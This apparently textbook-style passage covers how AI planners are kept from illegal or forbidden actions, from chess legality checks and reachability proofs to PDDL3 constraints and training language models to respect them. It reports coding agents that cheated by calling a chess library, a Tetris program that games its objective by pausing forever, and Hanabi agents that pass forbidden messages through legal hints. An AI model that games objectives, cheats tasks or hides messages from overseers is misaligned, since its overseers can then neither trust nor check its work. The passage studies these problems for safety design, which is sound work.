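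The impossible positions did little harm to the model's play. Its estimate of who had won remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. Longer searches still made the model stronger in Go and Gomoku, but in two of the three Atari games tested, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors in the estimates accumulated.

The move that MuZero plays is legal for a simple reason. Illegal moves are absent from the root, so every simulated line starts with a legal move. After the search, the program chooses among the moves at the root according to how often the search visited them. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, the program plays it in training with probability

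$$p_a = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}},$$

where the parameter $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited move. An illegal move has no visits and so has probability zero. The illegal moves further down can affect which legal move looks best, but they cannot reach the board. When the opponent has replied, the program gets a new list of legal moves and starts a new search.

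MuZero's search has the closure property, since every step in the tree comes from the fixed set of slots, but it does not check preconditions inside the tree. A plan validator would therefore reject some of its lines of play, and a person who played five moves of such a line without rechecking the rules might make an illegal move. This is safe because the game can supply a correct list of legal moves before every move. A planner that has learned its model of the physical world seldom has such a list.

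### Language models and illegal moves

AlphaZero and MuZero choose each move from a fixed set of slots. A language model writes its moves as text, so it can write a move to e9, a square that does not exist, as easily as a move to e8. Unless other software restricts it, its action vocabulary is every string it can write.

One remedy is to list the legal moves in the prompt. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ChessArena*, a platform on which language models play chess against each other. They gave each model the same 1,000 positions with and without the list, and measured how often the model answered with a legal move. The models date from 2025 or shortly before. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer.

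| Model | Legal moves with the list (%) | Legal moves without the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 99.4 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.8 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2 | 9.8 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| Program that picks a listed move at random | 100.0 | – |

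The list helps a great deal, and it usually helps weaker models more. Even with the list, however, seven of these eight models sometimes failed to give a legal move. Some of the failures may be answers that the software could not read, since Liu and colleagues also found that models often broke the required format. Even small failure rates add up over a game. If a model gives a legal move 97.5 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36 percent chance of making 40 legal moves in a row. At 99.6 percent, the chance is 85 percent.

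The random player, in the last row of the table, is the only player there with a closed vocabulary. It has no chess knowledge, but its few lines of code can only return an item from the list of legal moves, so it never makes an illegal one. In the games on the platform, it earned a higher rating than Qwen3-235B, which also had the list. Liu and colleagues say models that did worse than random did so mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce a legal move.

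Training can improve a model's play while making its moves legal less often. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess, first on examples and then with rewards based on analysis by Stockfish, a leading chess program. When the prompt listed the legal moves, the share of the model's answers that were among the three best moves rose from 13.4 to 40.2 percent, but the share that were legal fell from 96.2 to 92.9 percent. The fall came in the reward stage. Without the list, the legal share rose from 9.8 to 87.6 percent, so the training did teach the model a good deal about the rules.

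A model that knows the rules can still give illegal moves if it loses track of the position. In "blindfold" games, the model sees only the moves so far and has to work out the board itself. Without a list of legal moves, o3 gave a legal move 86.9 percent of the time in these games, down from 98.0 percent when it saw the board, and DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 82.5 to 44.6 percent. A move generator avoids this problem because it reads the stored position.

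Liu and colleagues also asked models to do a move generator's job by naming the piece on a given square and listing all its legal moves. On 200 such questions, 98.5 percent of the moves o3 listed were legal, and it listed 98.5 percent of all the legal moves. The best model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, scored 99.9 percent on both measures. Even 99.9 percent is poor by the standards of perft. A perft count to depth four from the starting position requires a generator to list 206,603 moves without a mistake, and an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 200 wrong ones.

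*ChessArena* gave the model the list of legal moves as text, whereas the benchmark *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) provides it on request. A model can call three tools, which show the board, list the legal moves, and make a move. It has ten turns of conversation to make each move and three attempts per turn to give a valid action, and it loses the game if it runs out of either. Forty-four models each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On average, running out of turns or attempts ended 71.9 percent of the games played by ordinary models and 24.4 percent of those played by reasoning models. These figures include every kind of invalid action, so they overstate the number of illegal moves. One model, o3 at medium effort, won all its games.

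Two models also played without the legal-moves tool. Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7 to 36.7 percent, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3 to 86.7 percent. With only 30 games in each setting, the rise could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that some models gain little from the list.

The tool that makes a move accepts any string as the move, so a model can submit an illegal move even after asking for the legal ones. The software behind the tool checks each string against the rules and rejects illegal moves before they reach the board. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, relied on the same kind of check in its August 2025 chess tournament between language models. It gave the models no list of legal moves, and a model forfeited the game if it failed four times in a row to name a legal move.

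The guarantee of legal play comes from the move generator and the code that enforces its list. Listing the legal moves in a prompt discourages illegal ones but does not close the vocabulary. For that, software has to control which moves reach the board. It can refuse unlisted moves, ask the model to score each listed move and play the highest-scoring one, or prevent the model from writing anything but a listed move. Newer models probably make fewer illegal moves than those of 2025, but even a very low rate only describes how a model has behaved and does not prevent it from making an illegal move.

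Language models can also write the move generator. Acher and Jézéquel had language models, working as coding agents, build 34 chess programs in 17 programming languages. The models included Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agents produced at least one working program in every language, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. They wrote correctness tests without being asked, and perft gave them an exact target to test against. A few of the programs called an existing chess library instead of implementing the game, which Acher and Jézéquel count as cheating, but a library's generator can supply the list of legal moves just as well. The rules of a game restrict only the acts that a player sends through the move interface, no matter who writes the generator.

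## Forbidden results reached through permitted acts

The robot in the storage building has no act for disabling the camera, yet its plan for bringing b1 from r1 to r3 disables the camera all the same, because it switches off o1 to stop the fan. The planner could not have aimed at the camera, because the domain model had no fact about one. One rule changes that:

```
(:derived (camera-dark) (not (powered o1)))
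```

With this line in the domain file and camera-dark declared as a predicate, camera-dark is true in the model whenever o1 is off. The line adds no act, so the vocabulary still has 34 ground actions. But if somebody writes camera-dark as the goal, the planner returns the one-step plan switch-off(o1). The line makes the model of the building more accurate, but it also lets a planner select a permitted act because it produces the forbidden result.

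Other forbidden results require a combination of permitted acts. Suppose the floor of r2 can carry three boxes but not four. No schema is called "overload the floor", and each drop looks harmless on its own, but a 12-step plan puts all four boxes in r2. Leaving out an act prevents a result only if no sequence of the remaining acts leads to it.

### Making the forbidden condition the goal

The domain author can check whether such a sequence exists by giving a planner the forbidden condition as its goal. Any plan it finds shows how the result comes about. If it searches every reachable state without finding a plan, then no plan for any other goal can pass through the forbidden condition, because the steps up to that point would themselves be a plan for reaching it.

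The robot's problem is small enough to search completely. The robot can be in any of three rooms. The four boxes have 189 possible arrangements, 81 with every box in a room and 108 with one in the robot's hand. The two outlets have four possible settings, which makes 3 × 189 × 4 = 2,268 states. A breadth-first search begins with the starting state, lists the 5 states one act away, then the 11 new states two acts away, and continues until a round adds nothing new. It first finds a state with a dark camera in the first round and one with an overloaded floor in the twelfth. The full search reaches all 2,268 states. The camera is dark in 1,134 of them, and the floor is overloaded in 12.

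The search can also show whether a job depends on the forbidden result. If it discards every state in which the camera is dark, only 80 states remain reachable, and b1 is not in r3 in any of them, so every plan that brings b1 to r3 turns the camera off on the way.

With $n$ boxes there are $12 \cdot 3^{n-1}(n+3)$ states, or about 321 billion for 20 boxes. The domain file is the same for 20 boxes as for four, and the problem file is only slightly longer.

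### How hard the check is in general

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No method is therefore likely to be fast on every problem, even one that avoids listing the states one by one.

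The first half of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough. To decide whether at most $N$ steps lead from one state to another, the program tries every state as a midpoint and checks whether each half of the path can be done in at most $N/2$ steps. Since $N$ halves each time, the program needs to store only about $\log_2 N$ states at once. The robot's problem has 22 facts, so a shortest plan has at most $2^{22}$ steps, and storing about 22 midpoints is enough. The program saves memory by repeating work, so it can take a very long time.

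In the second half of the proof, Bylander translated each possible step of a Turing machine with a limited tape into an act. The number of acts is proportional to the number of transitions times the number of tape squares. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore also quickly solve any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Bylander also looked for restrictions on the acts that make the question easier, and few of them help.

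| Restriction on every act | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| At most one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| At most one precondition | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only make facts true | NP-complete |
| At most one precondition, and a fixed limit on the number of facts in the goal | Polynomial |
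| Positive preconditions only, and one effect | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial |

The limit on the number of goal facts suits a safety check, because a forbidden condition is often a single fact. If every act has at most one precondition, a search backwards from that fact only has to track one fact at a time. But most useful acts need more than one precondition, and the robot's pick has three. It is still unknown whether planning is NP-complete even when each act has one precondition and one effect, the case studied in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

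A short domain file does not make the check easier. Haslum and Corrêa point out that one action schema and one predicate that changes during the plan are enough for PSPACE-hardness, as their universal domain shows. So a reviewer who can read the domain file in a minute may still have no practical way to work out which states it allows. These results describe the worst case, though, and many domains are far easier.

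### Proofs that no plan exists

A plan validator cannot confirm that no plan exists. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, had the planner output a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate describes a set of states $S$ with three properties:

1. The starting state is in $S$.
2. No goal state is in $S$.
3. Taking any applicable act in a state of $S$ leads to a state that is also in $S$.

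A plan would have to start inside $S$ and end outside it, and the third property rules that out. Such a set exists for every unsolvable problem, because the set of all its reachable states has the three properties.

If the domain author changes the switch-off schema so that it no longer accepts o1, the vocabulary shrinks to 33 ground actions. The set of all states in which o1 is on is then a certificate that the camera never goes dark. It contains the starting state, it contains no state with a dark camera, and no remaining act leads out of it, because none turns o1 off. The set has 1,134 members, but a single fact defines it, so the checker can test the third property one act at a time without listing any states. In more complicated problems, the shortest description of a suitable set can be enormous.

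Eriksson and colleagues tested the method on 702 benchmark problems that have no solution, giving the planner 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory for each. They ran the planner with two heuristics, which are rules for estimating how far a state is from the goal.

| | First heuristic | Second heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Planner showed that no plan exists | 212 | 223 |
| Planner also produced a certificate | 136 | 191 |
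| Checker confirmed the certificate | 123 | 155 |

The planner gave no answer for more than two thirds of the problems, though the software was a first attempt and some of the benchmarks came from a competition for proving unsolvability, which makes them harder than a typical domain. For a safety check, giving no answer is very different from proving that no plan exists, although neither produces a plan. To discourage guessing, the competition disqualified planners from any domain in which they wrongly declared a problem unsolvable.

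A weaker proof, that no plan below a given cost reaches the forbidden condition, is sometimes enough. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for such bounds. The certificate describes pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it, and otherwise follows the same three-part argument. If each act costs 1 and the controller stops the robot after 20 steps, a proof that reaching the forbidden condition takes at least 21 steps shows that the robot can't reach it in one run.

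All these proofs start from the particular state given in the problem file. Like Grundke and colleagues, Shleyfman and Karpas (2018), in *Position Paper*, want domain files to constrain the starting facts. Without such constraints, a planner cannot prove from the domain file alone that a block never gets on top of itself, because a block might start that way.

Part of the work does carry over from one problem to the next. Shleyfman and Karpas describe how Fast Downward, a widely used planner, finds possible invariants from the domain file alone. In a transport domain, for example, it finds that no act increases the number of places where a truck is, so for each problem it only needs to check that each truck starts in one place. The same approach works for the restricted switch-off schema. Once o1 is on, no act can turn it off, however many boxes and outlets the problem file adds. The domain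 author can prove this once and then check only that o1 is on at the start of each problem.

### Counting only violations on the way to a goal

Making the forbidden condition the goal can also find problems that no real plan would cause. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) uses a microwave oven as an example. Starting the oven with the door open leads to an error state, so the check reports the one-step sequence "start oven". But a planner whose goal is to heat food will close the door first, because entering the error state doesn't help it heat the food. Shrinah and Eder worry that such false alarms lead designers to restrict a model needlessly and to overlook real problems.

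They therefore count a sequence as a violation only if it meets three conditions. It must break the safety property, it must achieve the planner's actual goal, and it must not be redundant, meaning that no shorter selection of its steps would achieve the goal as well. To search for such sequences they used Spin, a model checker (a program that searches the states of a system for violations of a given property). If $p$ is the condition that every state should satisfy, $g$ is the goal, and $F$ means "at some point", Spin tests the property

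$$p' = \neg\,(F\,\neg p \,\wedge\, F\,g).$$

A counterexample to $p'$ is a sequence that breaks $p$ at some point and reaches $g$ at some point. Shrinah and Eder also gave every act a condition that blocks it once the goal holds, because a planner stops when it reaches the goal.

The method was tested on a competition domain in which a diver photographs an underwater cave. Each swim and each photograph uses up an oxygen tank, and the diver must not end up at an underwater location without a full tank, except at the entrance. The full goal is for the diver to photograph the first location and return to the surface.

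| What the check asks for | What it finds |
|---|---|
| The diver drowns | The diver enters with one tank, swims to the first location and drowns |
| The diver drowns and there is a photograph | The diver enters with two tanks, takes the photograph and drowns |
| The diver drowns and the full goal holds at some point | The diver returns safely, then goes back in and drowns |
| The same, with no acts allowed after the goal | Nothing |

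Shrinah and Eder conclude that the model is safe for this property and this goal. They dismiss the second sequence because its goal omits the diver's return, which every goal in the competition includes. But the same domain file gives a plan that drowns the diver when the goal mentions only the photograph. The safety of the last row therefore depends on whoever writes the problem file, who could leave out the return by mistake.

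The robot example shows how much the answer can depend on the goal. The property is that the camera stays on, and the starting state is the usual one.

| Goal | Non-redundant plan that darkens the camera |
|---|---|
| Robot holds b1 | None |
| o2 is off | None |
| b1 is in r2 | pick(b1, r1), switch-off(o1), move(r1, r3), move(r3, r2), drop(b1, r2) |
| b1 is in r3 | pick(b1, r1), switch-off(o1), move(r1, r3), drop(b1, r3) |

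The first two goals each have only one non-redundant plan, a single act. For the third goal, a planner that looks for the shortest plan would go straight from r1 to r2 and leave the camera on. The detour through r3 still counts as a violation, because removing any of its steps would keep it from reaching the goal.

Unlike the closure property, a goal-constrained verification result holds only for the goal that was checked. The domain that passed for the first two goals fails in one step if the goal is camera-dark itself. Shrinah and Eder accept this limit because planners also work on one goal at a time, and they expect that some applications have few enough useful goals to check each one. The result also depends on the starting state. A robot starts each delivery where the last one ended, so each new task needs a new check.

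The assumption that plans are not redundant is also strong. In 1971, STRIPS produced a plan that included climbing on a box for no reason. The blocking condition that Shrinah and Eder added does not fully enforce the assumption, because it stops acts only after the goal is reached. For the goal of holding b1, Spin would report switch-off(o1) followed by pick(b1, r1), although the second step alone achieves the goal. This error is on the safe side, and it covers planners that sometimes add useless steps.

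The method also depends on the translation from PDDL into Spin's own language, which Shrinah and Eder did not verify. Wang and Abdulaziz proved their own translation correct because, without such a proof, a result about the translated model may not hold for the original.

### Hanabi: forbidden messages in permitted hints

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which every player can see the others' cards but not their own (van den Bergh 2015, *Hanabi*). The players build five piles, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card in the piles, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint points out to one teammate all the cards of one colour or one rank in that teammate's hand. The rules forbid players to say anything else about the cards, so "Play your third card" cannot be represented as a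 move.

Players can get the message across anyway if they agree beforehand on what the hints mean. In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), Cox and colleagues took the idea from puzzles in which people have to guess the colour of their own hats. In a game with five players, each hand has four cards. Everybody learns the same rule for turning a hand into a number from 0 to 7, where 0 to 3 mean "play the first, second, third or fourth card" and 4 to 7 mean "discard the first, second, third or fourth card". The player who gives the hint adds up the numbers of the other four hands and takes the remainder after division by 8:

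$$h = (n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4) \bmod 8.$$

The player can give eight kinds of hint, since they can choose any of four teammates and either a colour or a rank. So the kind of hint can stand for $h$. Each teammate sees three of the four hands and subtracts their numbers from $h$ to get the number of their own hand.

Suppose player A gives the hint, and the hands of B, C, D and E have the numbers 2, 5, 0 and 6. The sum is 13, so $h$ is 5, which could stand for a colour hint to C.

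| Player | Sum of the three hands the player sees | $h$ minus that sum, modulo 8 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 + 0 + 6 = 11 | 2 | Play the third card |
| C | 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 | 5 | Discard the second card |
| D | 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 | 0 | Play the first card |
| E | 2 + 5 + 0 = 7 | 6 | Discard the third card |

Under the rules, A has given a hint only to C, identifying which cards are, say, red, but all four teammates can work out from it what to do. The hint is a choice among eight, so it carries three bits of information. Each teammate gets three bits about their own hand from it, because each already knows the other three teammates' numbers.

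The more complex of the article's two strategies gets a perfect score in 75 percent of games. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) describes a program by Jeff Wu that uses the same idea and gets a perfect score in about 90 percent of four-player games. The table gives average scores when copies of a program play together. The first two rows come from *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) and the last from *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022).

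| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTFWThat (Wu's hat-guessing program) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| ACHA (learned by playing) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Best result known in 2022 | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

Wu's program with an added search had the best result in 2022 for three or more players. With two players, hat-guessing loses its main advantage because only one person reads the hint, and the best program used a learned strategy with search.

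None of this breaks the rules, as long as every hint is legal. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) excludes another hat-guessing program from its comparison because that program relied on illegal hints. Players object to hat-guessing even when the hints are legal. Will, a hobby player with a blog, writes that even people who play with conventions typically frown on it as "too strong".

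Milder conventions are common. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), competitive players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its system. An inspector could read that system. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves develop conventions that nobody wrote down, and *The Hanabi Challenge* found that separate training runs with similar scores can learn very different ones. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives a small example in which one player sees one of two hands and sends one of two signals. Either signal can come to mean either hand, so players from different training runs may misunderstand each other.

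The reachability check would not find the forbidden message, because a state of the game records the cards and the remaining hints but not what B has learned about B's own hand. Removing acts helps only by giving players fewer to choose from. If the rules allowed a single kind of hint, a hint could no longer stand for a number, but it would also be nearly useless for its proper purpose. Players could also still send messages through their plays, discards and timing. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) mentions research on eye gaze and timing as further channels between players.

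### The paused Tetris game

In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII described a program that learned to play Nintendo Entertainment System games. It used a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score. It then tried short sequences of button presses in an emulator, a software copy of the console, and kept those that raised the numbers most.

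The method did well at the start of *Super Mario Bros.* and badly at *Tetris*, where the player must fit falling pieces into complete rows. The program stacked the pieces with little regard for rows. Just before the stack reached the top and ended the game, the program pressed pause and never resumed.

The program's vocabulary was closed, since it could only press the buttons on the controller, and pausing is legal. Its model of the game was also complete, because the emulator computed the real effect of every button. The fault was in its objective. Any other choice would soon have lost the game and lowered the numbers in that objective, so a paused screen was the best result available.

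A player needs the Start button to begin a game of *Tetris*, just as the robot needs switch-off(o1) to get past the fan, so Murphy could not simply have removed the button from the vocabulary. He could have masked it once play began, but the program would then have lost the game. A reachability check would not have separated good pauses from bad ones, because a paused game looks the same after one second as after a year.

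## Telling the planner which results are forbidden

The rule for camera-dark lets a planner work out that switch-off(o1) darkens the camera, but nothing in the domain file marks this result as bad. The domain author can mark it as forbidden and have the planner reject every plan that causes it.

An author can forbid an act by leaving it out of the model, but can forbid a result only if the model has some way to express it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, list missing vocabulary among the reasons why plans have harmful side effects, because whoever sets the goal cannot rule out an effect that the model has no facts for, "at least not in a direct way". Sometimes the author can rule it out indirectly. For example, the original storage domain has no fact about the camera, but an author who knows the wiring can require that o1 stay powered.

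### The dont-disturb constraint

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. Leaving out the delete action would not help much here, because deleting files is a reasonable way to free space and only some deletions do harm.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a score for every state of the world, but a planner that looks for the best plan may have to examine all of them. They chose constraints instead, so that the planner can stop at any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies them. The first constraint is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence about facts in the model. For the files, it reads

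$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file})).$$

Every $f$ must be on tape or still exist as a file. Let $W_0$ be the description of the world at the start and $W_j$ the description after act $j$ of a plan with $n$ acts. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every way $\theta$ of putting particular objects in place of the variables,

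$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the sentence on its right follows from the description on its left. So the planner must not create new violations, but it need not repair old ones. If C requires that others cannot read a user's files, and one file is already readable when the order arrives, the planner can leave it that way.

A dont-disturb constraint protects only conditions that already hold when the plan starts. Any set of these constraints is therefore consistent, since a plan with no acts satisfies them all. The drawback is that if an earlier task left the camera off, a constraint to keep it on does not apply in the next task.

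### Four responses to a threat

Weld and Etzioni's planner adds an act to a plan because one of the act's effects achieves the goal or a precondition of another act. Before adding it, the planner compares each effect with each constraint and works out the condition $R$ under which the effect would violate the constraint. For example, if the constraint is P ∨ Q and an effect makes P false, then $R$ is "Q is false". If a violation is possible, the planner can respond in four ways.

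| Response | When it works | What the planner does | Example with a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect already held at the start | Adds the act | The camera was off anyway |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition | Adds the act, and a subgoal that makes the condition false beforehand | Cutting the power darkens the camera only if its battery is flat, so the planner charges the battery first |
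| Evade | $R$ can be false after the act | Adds the act, and a subgoal that ensures this | The constraint is "camera on or guard on duty", so the planner calls a guard first |
| Refuse | Always | Drops the act and looks for another way | The planner keeps the power on |

In the disk example, the planner considers deleting paper.tex. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, and $R$ is that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront the effect, because deletion is unconditional. It can evade by copying the file to tape first, or it can refuse.

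Each comparison takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint, so the test is fast. Refusing acts can speed up the search by leaving fewer branches to explore, but it can also slow the search down, because the planner may have to look much deeper for a safe plan. If no safe plan exists, the planner may never halt.

Weld and Etzioni state that the guarantee assumes the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, nobody else changes the world, and every act is indivisible and has fully predictable effects. They also ban rules like the one for camera-dark, so each act has to list every fact it changes.

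### Cleaning up afterwards

Some results are acceptable for a while if the planner undoes them. For these Weld and Etzioni defined restore(C), which a plan satisfies for a goal $G$ if, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta.$$

A restore constraint applies only to the final state. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore, so a restore constraint is dropped if the goal contradicts it. In their example, a program uncompresses old mail files to search them and must compress them again when it has finished.

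The planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds a cleanup goal for each fact it has to put back. Cleaning can itself make a mess, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner tests the cleanup acts too. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and keeps the rest of the plan. This procedure can miss a tidy plan, because if two acts would achieve the goal and the planner picks the one that leaves a permanent mess, it does not go back to try the other.

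To use either constraint on the robot, the domain author can add a fact camera-on, list it among the starting facts, and write the effect into switch-off:

```
(:action switch-off
  :parameters (?o - outlet)
  :precondition (powered ?o)
  :effect (and (not (powered ?o))
               (when (= ?o o1) (not (camera-on)))))
```

The switch-on schema needs a matching line that makes camera-on true again. The results depend on the goal.

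| Goal | With dont-disturb(camera-on) | With restore(camera-on) |
|---|---|---|
| b1 is in r2 | pick(b1, r1), move(r1, r2), drop(b1, r2) | The same plan |
| b1 is in r3 | No plan | pick(b1, r1), switch-off(o1), move(r1, r3), drop(b1, r3), switch-on(o1) |
| The camera is off | No plan | switch-off(o1) |

For the second goal, the planner considers switch-off(o1) to stop the fan. Under dont-disturb, it must reject this act because the camera was on at the start, the condition that o1 equals o1 cannot be false, and the constraint offers no alternative the planner could use to evade it. No other act stops the fan, so there is no plan, which agrees with the exhaustive search in the previous section. Under restore, the planner adds switch-on(o1) as a fifth act, and the camera is off for part of the delivery. That might be long enough for a burglar, so the author has to decide whether a short gap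 is acceptable.

The 1998 version of PDDL had a field for safety constraints, and its manual repeated the example of files and tape. But Ghallab and colleagues required only that a violated constraint become true again by the end of the plan, so a plan could delete a file with no copy on tape and recreate it later. Under dont-disturb, the planner must reject that plan because the file is neither on disk nor on tape for a few steps.

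In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues try to avoid harms without making the author list each one. One of their methods looks for the plan that changes the fewest facts beyond those in the goal. For the goal of having b1 in r3, that plan brings the robot back to r1 and turns o1 on again, even in the original domain, which does not mention the camera. The only side effect left is that b1 is no longer in r1. Like restore, the method compares only the first and last states, so the camera still goes dark on the way.

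The plan that makes the fewest changes may not do the least harm, so another of their methods counts the goals that a plan prevents others from achieving. In their example, a truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot cross the oil. The direct route to a factory blocks three goals of a beaver and a raccoon, while a plan that cleans up some of the oil blocks only one. Both methods can count only changes that the model represents, and Klassen and colleagues note that hand-written domains often lack symbols for many side effects.

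### Constraints on the whole course of a plan

PDDL3, the version of PDDL for the 2006 planning competition, has a more flexible notation. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) defines constraints on the sequence of states that a plan passes through.

| Constraint | Satisfied if |
|---|---|
| (always φ) | φ is true in every state, including the first |
| (sometime φ) | φ is true in at least one state |
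| (at-most-once φ) | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state |
| (at end φ) | φ is true in the last state |

For the robot, (always (powered o1)) rules out every plan that brings b1 to r3, while (at end (powered o1)) allows the five-act plan. Since "always" includes the starting state, no plan is valid if o1 is off at the start. A dont-disturb constraint would rule out nothing in that case.

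PDDL3 constraints can go in the problem file or the domain file. Gerevini and Long allow them in the domain file because some safety conditions, such as laws and operating procedures, apply to every task even though they are not physical limits. They allow constraints only on facts, although they see value in constraints on acts too. To forbid an act, an author must therefore give the act an effect that records it, and forbid that effect.

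PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006), the person writing the planning problem gives each preference a weight, and the planner adds up the weights of those that the plan violates. A preference for having the camera on at the end resembles restore, but the planner may leave the camera off when switching it on again would add a larger penalty than violating the preference. Under restore, the planner turns the camera back on if it can, however large the penalty.

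### Training language models to respect constraints

Two projects by overlapping teams use PDDL3 constraints to train language models as planners. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to four standard domains, in which a planner stacks blocks, ferries cars, carries objects with grippers or tightens nuts. One constraint forbids a particular gripper from ever carrying anything, as if it were broken. Another lets each worker enter the tool shed at most once.

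Training had two stages. The models first learned from plans that a classical planner had found and VAL had approved. They then wrote several plans for each problem, and VAL graded them. A correct plan scored 1, and an unreadable plan scored −1. Plans that broke a constraint, broke a precondition or missed the goal scored in between. These plans scored higher if they went wrong later or came closer to the goal. The table averages the results for 50 new problems in each of the four domains.

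| Model and stage | Correct plans (%) | Plans that broke a constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, after examples | 87 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B, after rewards | 95.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-8B, before training | 0 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, after examples | 72 | 6.5 |
| Llama-8B, after rewards | 85.5 | 2 |

Llama-8B broke more constraints after the first stage than before it, probably because more of its plans ran far enough to break one.

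Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, used a similar method to fit planners onto small computers that a robot can carry. They kept a training problem only if the constraint ruled out the plan that a classical planner had found without it, and if another plan satisfied the constraint. They trained Qwen3-4B on three equal-sized sets of correct plans. When the plans came from problems without constraints, 80 percent of the model's goal-reaching plans broke a constraint in the test. When every plan came from a problem in which the constraint had changed the solution, 0.8 percent did.

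The SLoSa checker looks for errors in a fixed order and stops at the first one. Three of its error classes each correspond to a different barrier against an unwanted act. The percentages are for 200 test problems. GPT-5.6 Sol was not trained for the task, and Llama-8B had completed both stages of training.

| Barrier | Robot's step that it stops | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Llama-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
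| Vocabulary: the act or object must exist | disable-camera(o1) | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Precondition: the act must be possible now | move(r1, r3) while the fan blows | 73.0 | 18.0 |
| Constraint: the result must be allowed | switch-off(o1) when o1 must stay powered | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| *Safe plan that misses the goal* | | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| *Correct plan* | | 26.5 | 74.0 |

The first class also includes answers that the checker could not read. The small numbers in the third row are weak evidence that the models are safe, because the checker tests constraints only on plans that pass the first two barriers, and 73 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans did not. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which probably hurt the large ones. GPT-5.2, an older model, solved all 96 of the large problems on which Fan and colleagues compared it with classical planners, in about 100 seconds each.

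The researchers disagree about which error is worse. Fan and colleagues punish a broken constraint more heavily than a broken precondition, because a constraint states an explicit safety rule. Xu and colleagues punish a broken precondition more heavily, because it prevents the plan from being carried out to the end. The choice affects what a model learns, but neither version of the training guarantees a safe plan. As in chess, the guarantee comes from the software that rejects bad answers. When Xu and colleagues let Llama-8B revise rejected plans, up to three rounds in all, its success rate rose from 74 to 77.5 percent. The system accepted no plan for the other problems.

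### Omitting the act or forbidding the result

The two methods suit different harms, as some cases from the storage building show.

| Harm | Omitting acts | Forbidding the result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot smashes the camera | Write no schema for smashing | Needs a fact for a broken camera, and an effect on every act that can break it |
| The camera loses power | Remove switch-off(o1), which ends all deliveries to r3 | One line, which can allow a short gap |
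| Four boxes overload the floor of r2 | Remove drop(b1, r2), which keeps b1 out of r2 even when the room is empty | One line, and all 34 acts remain |
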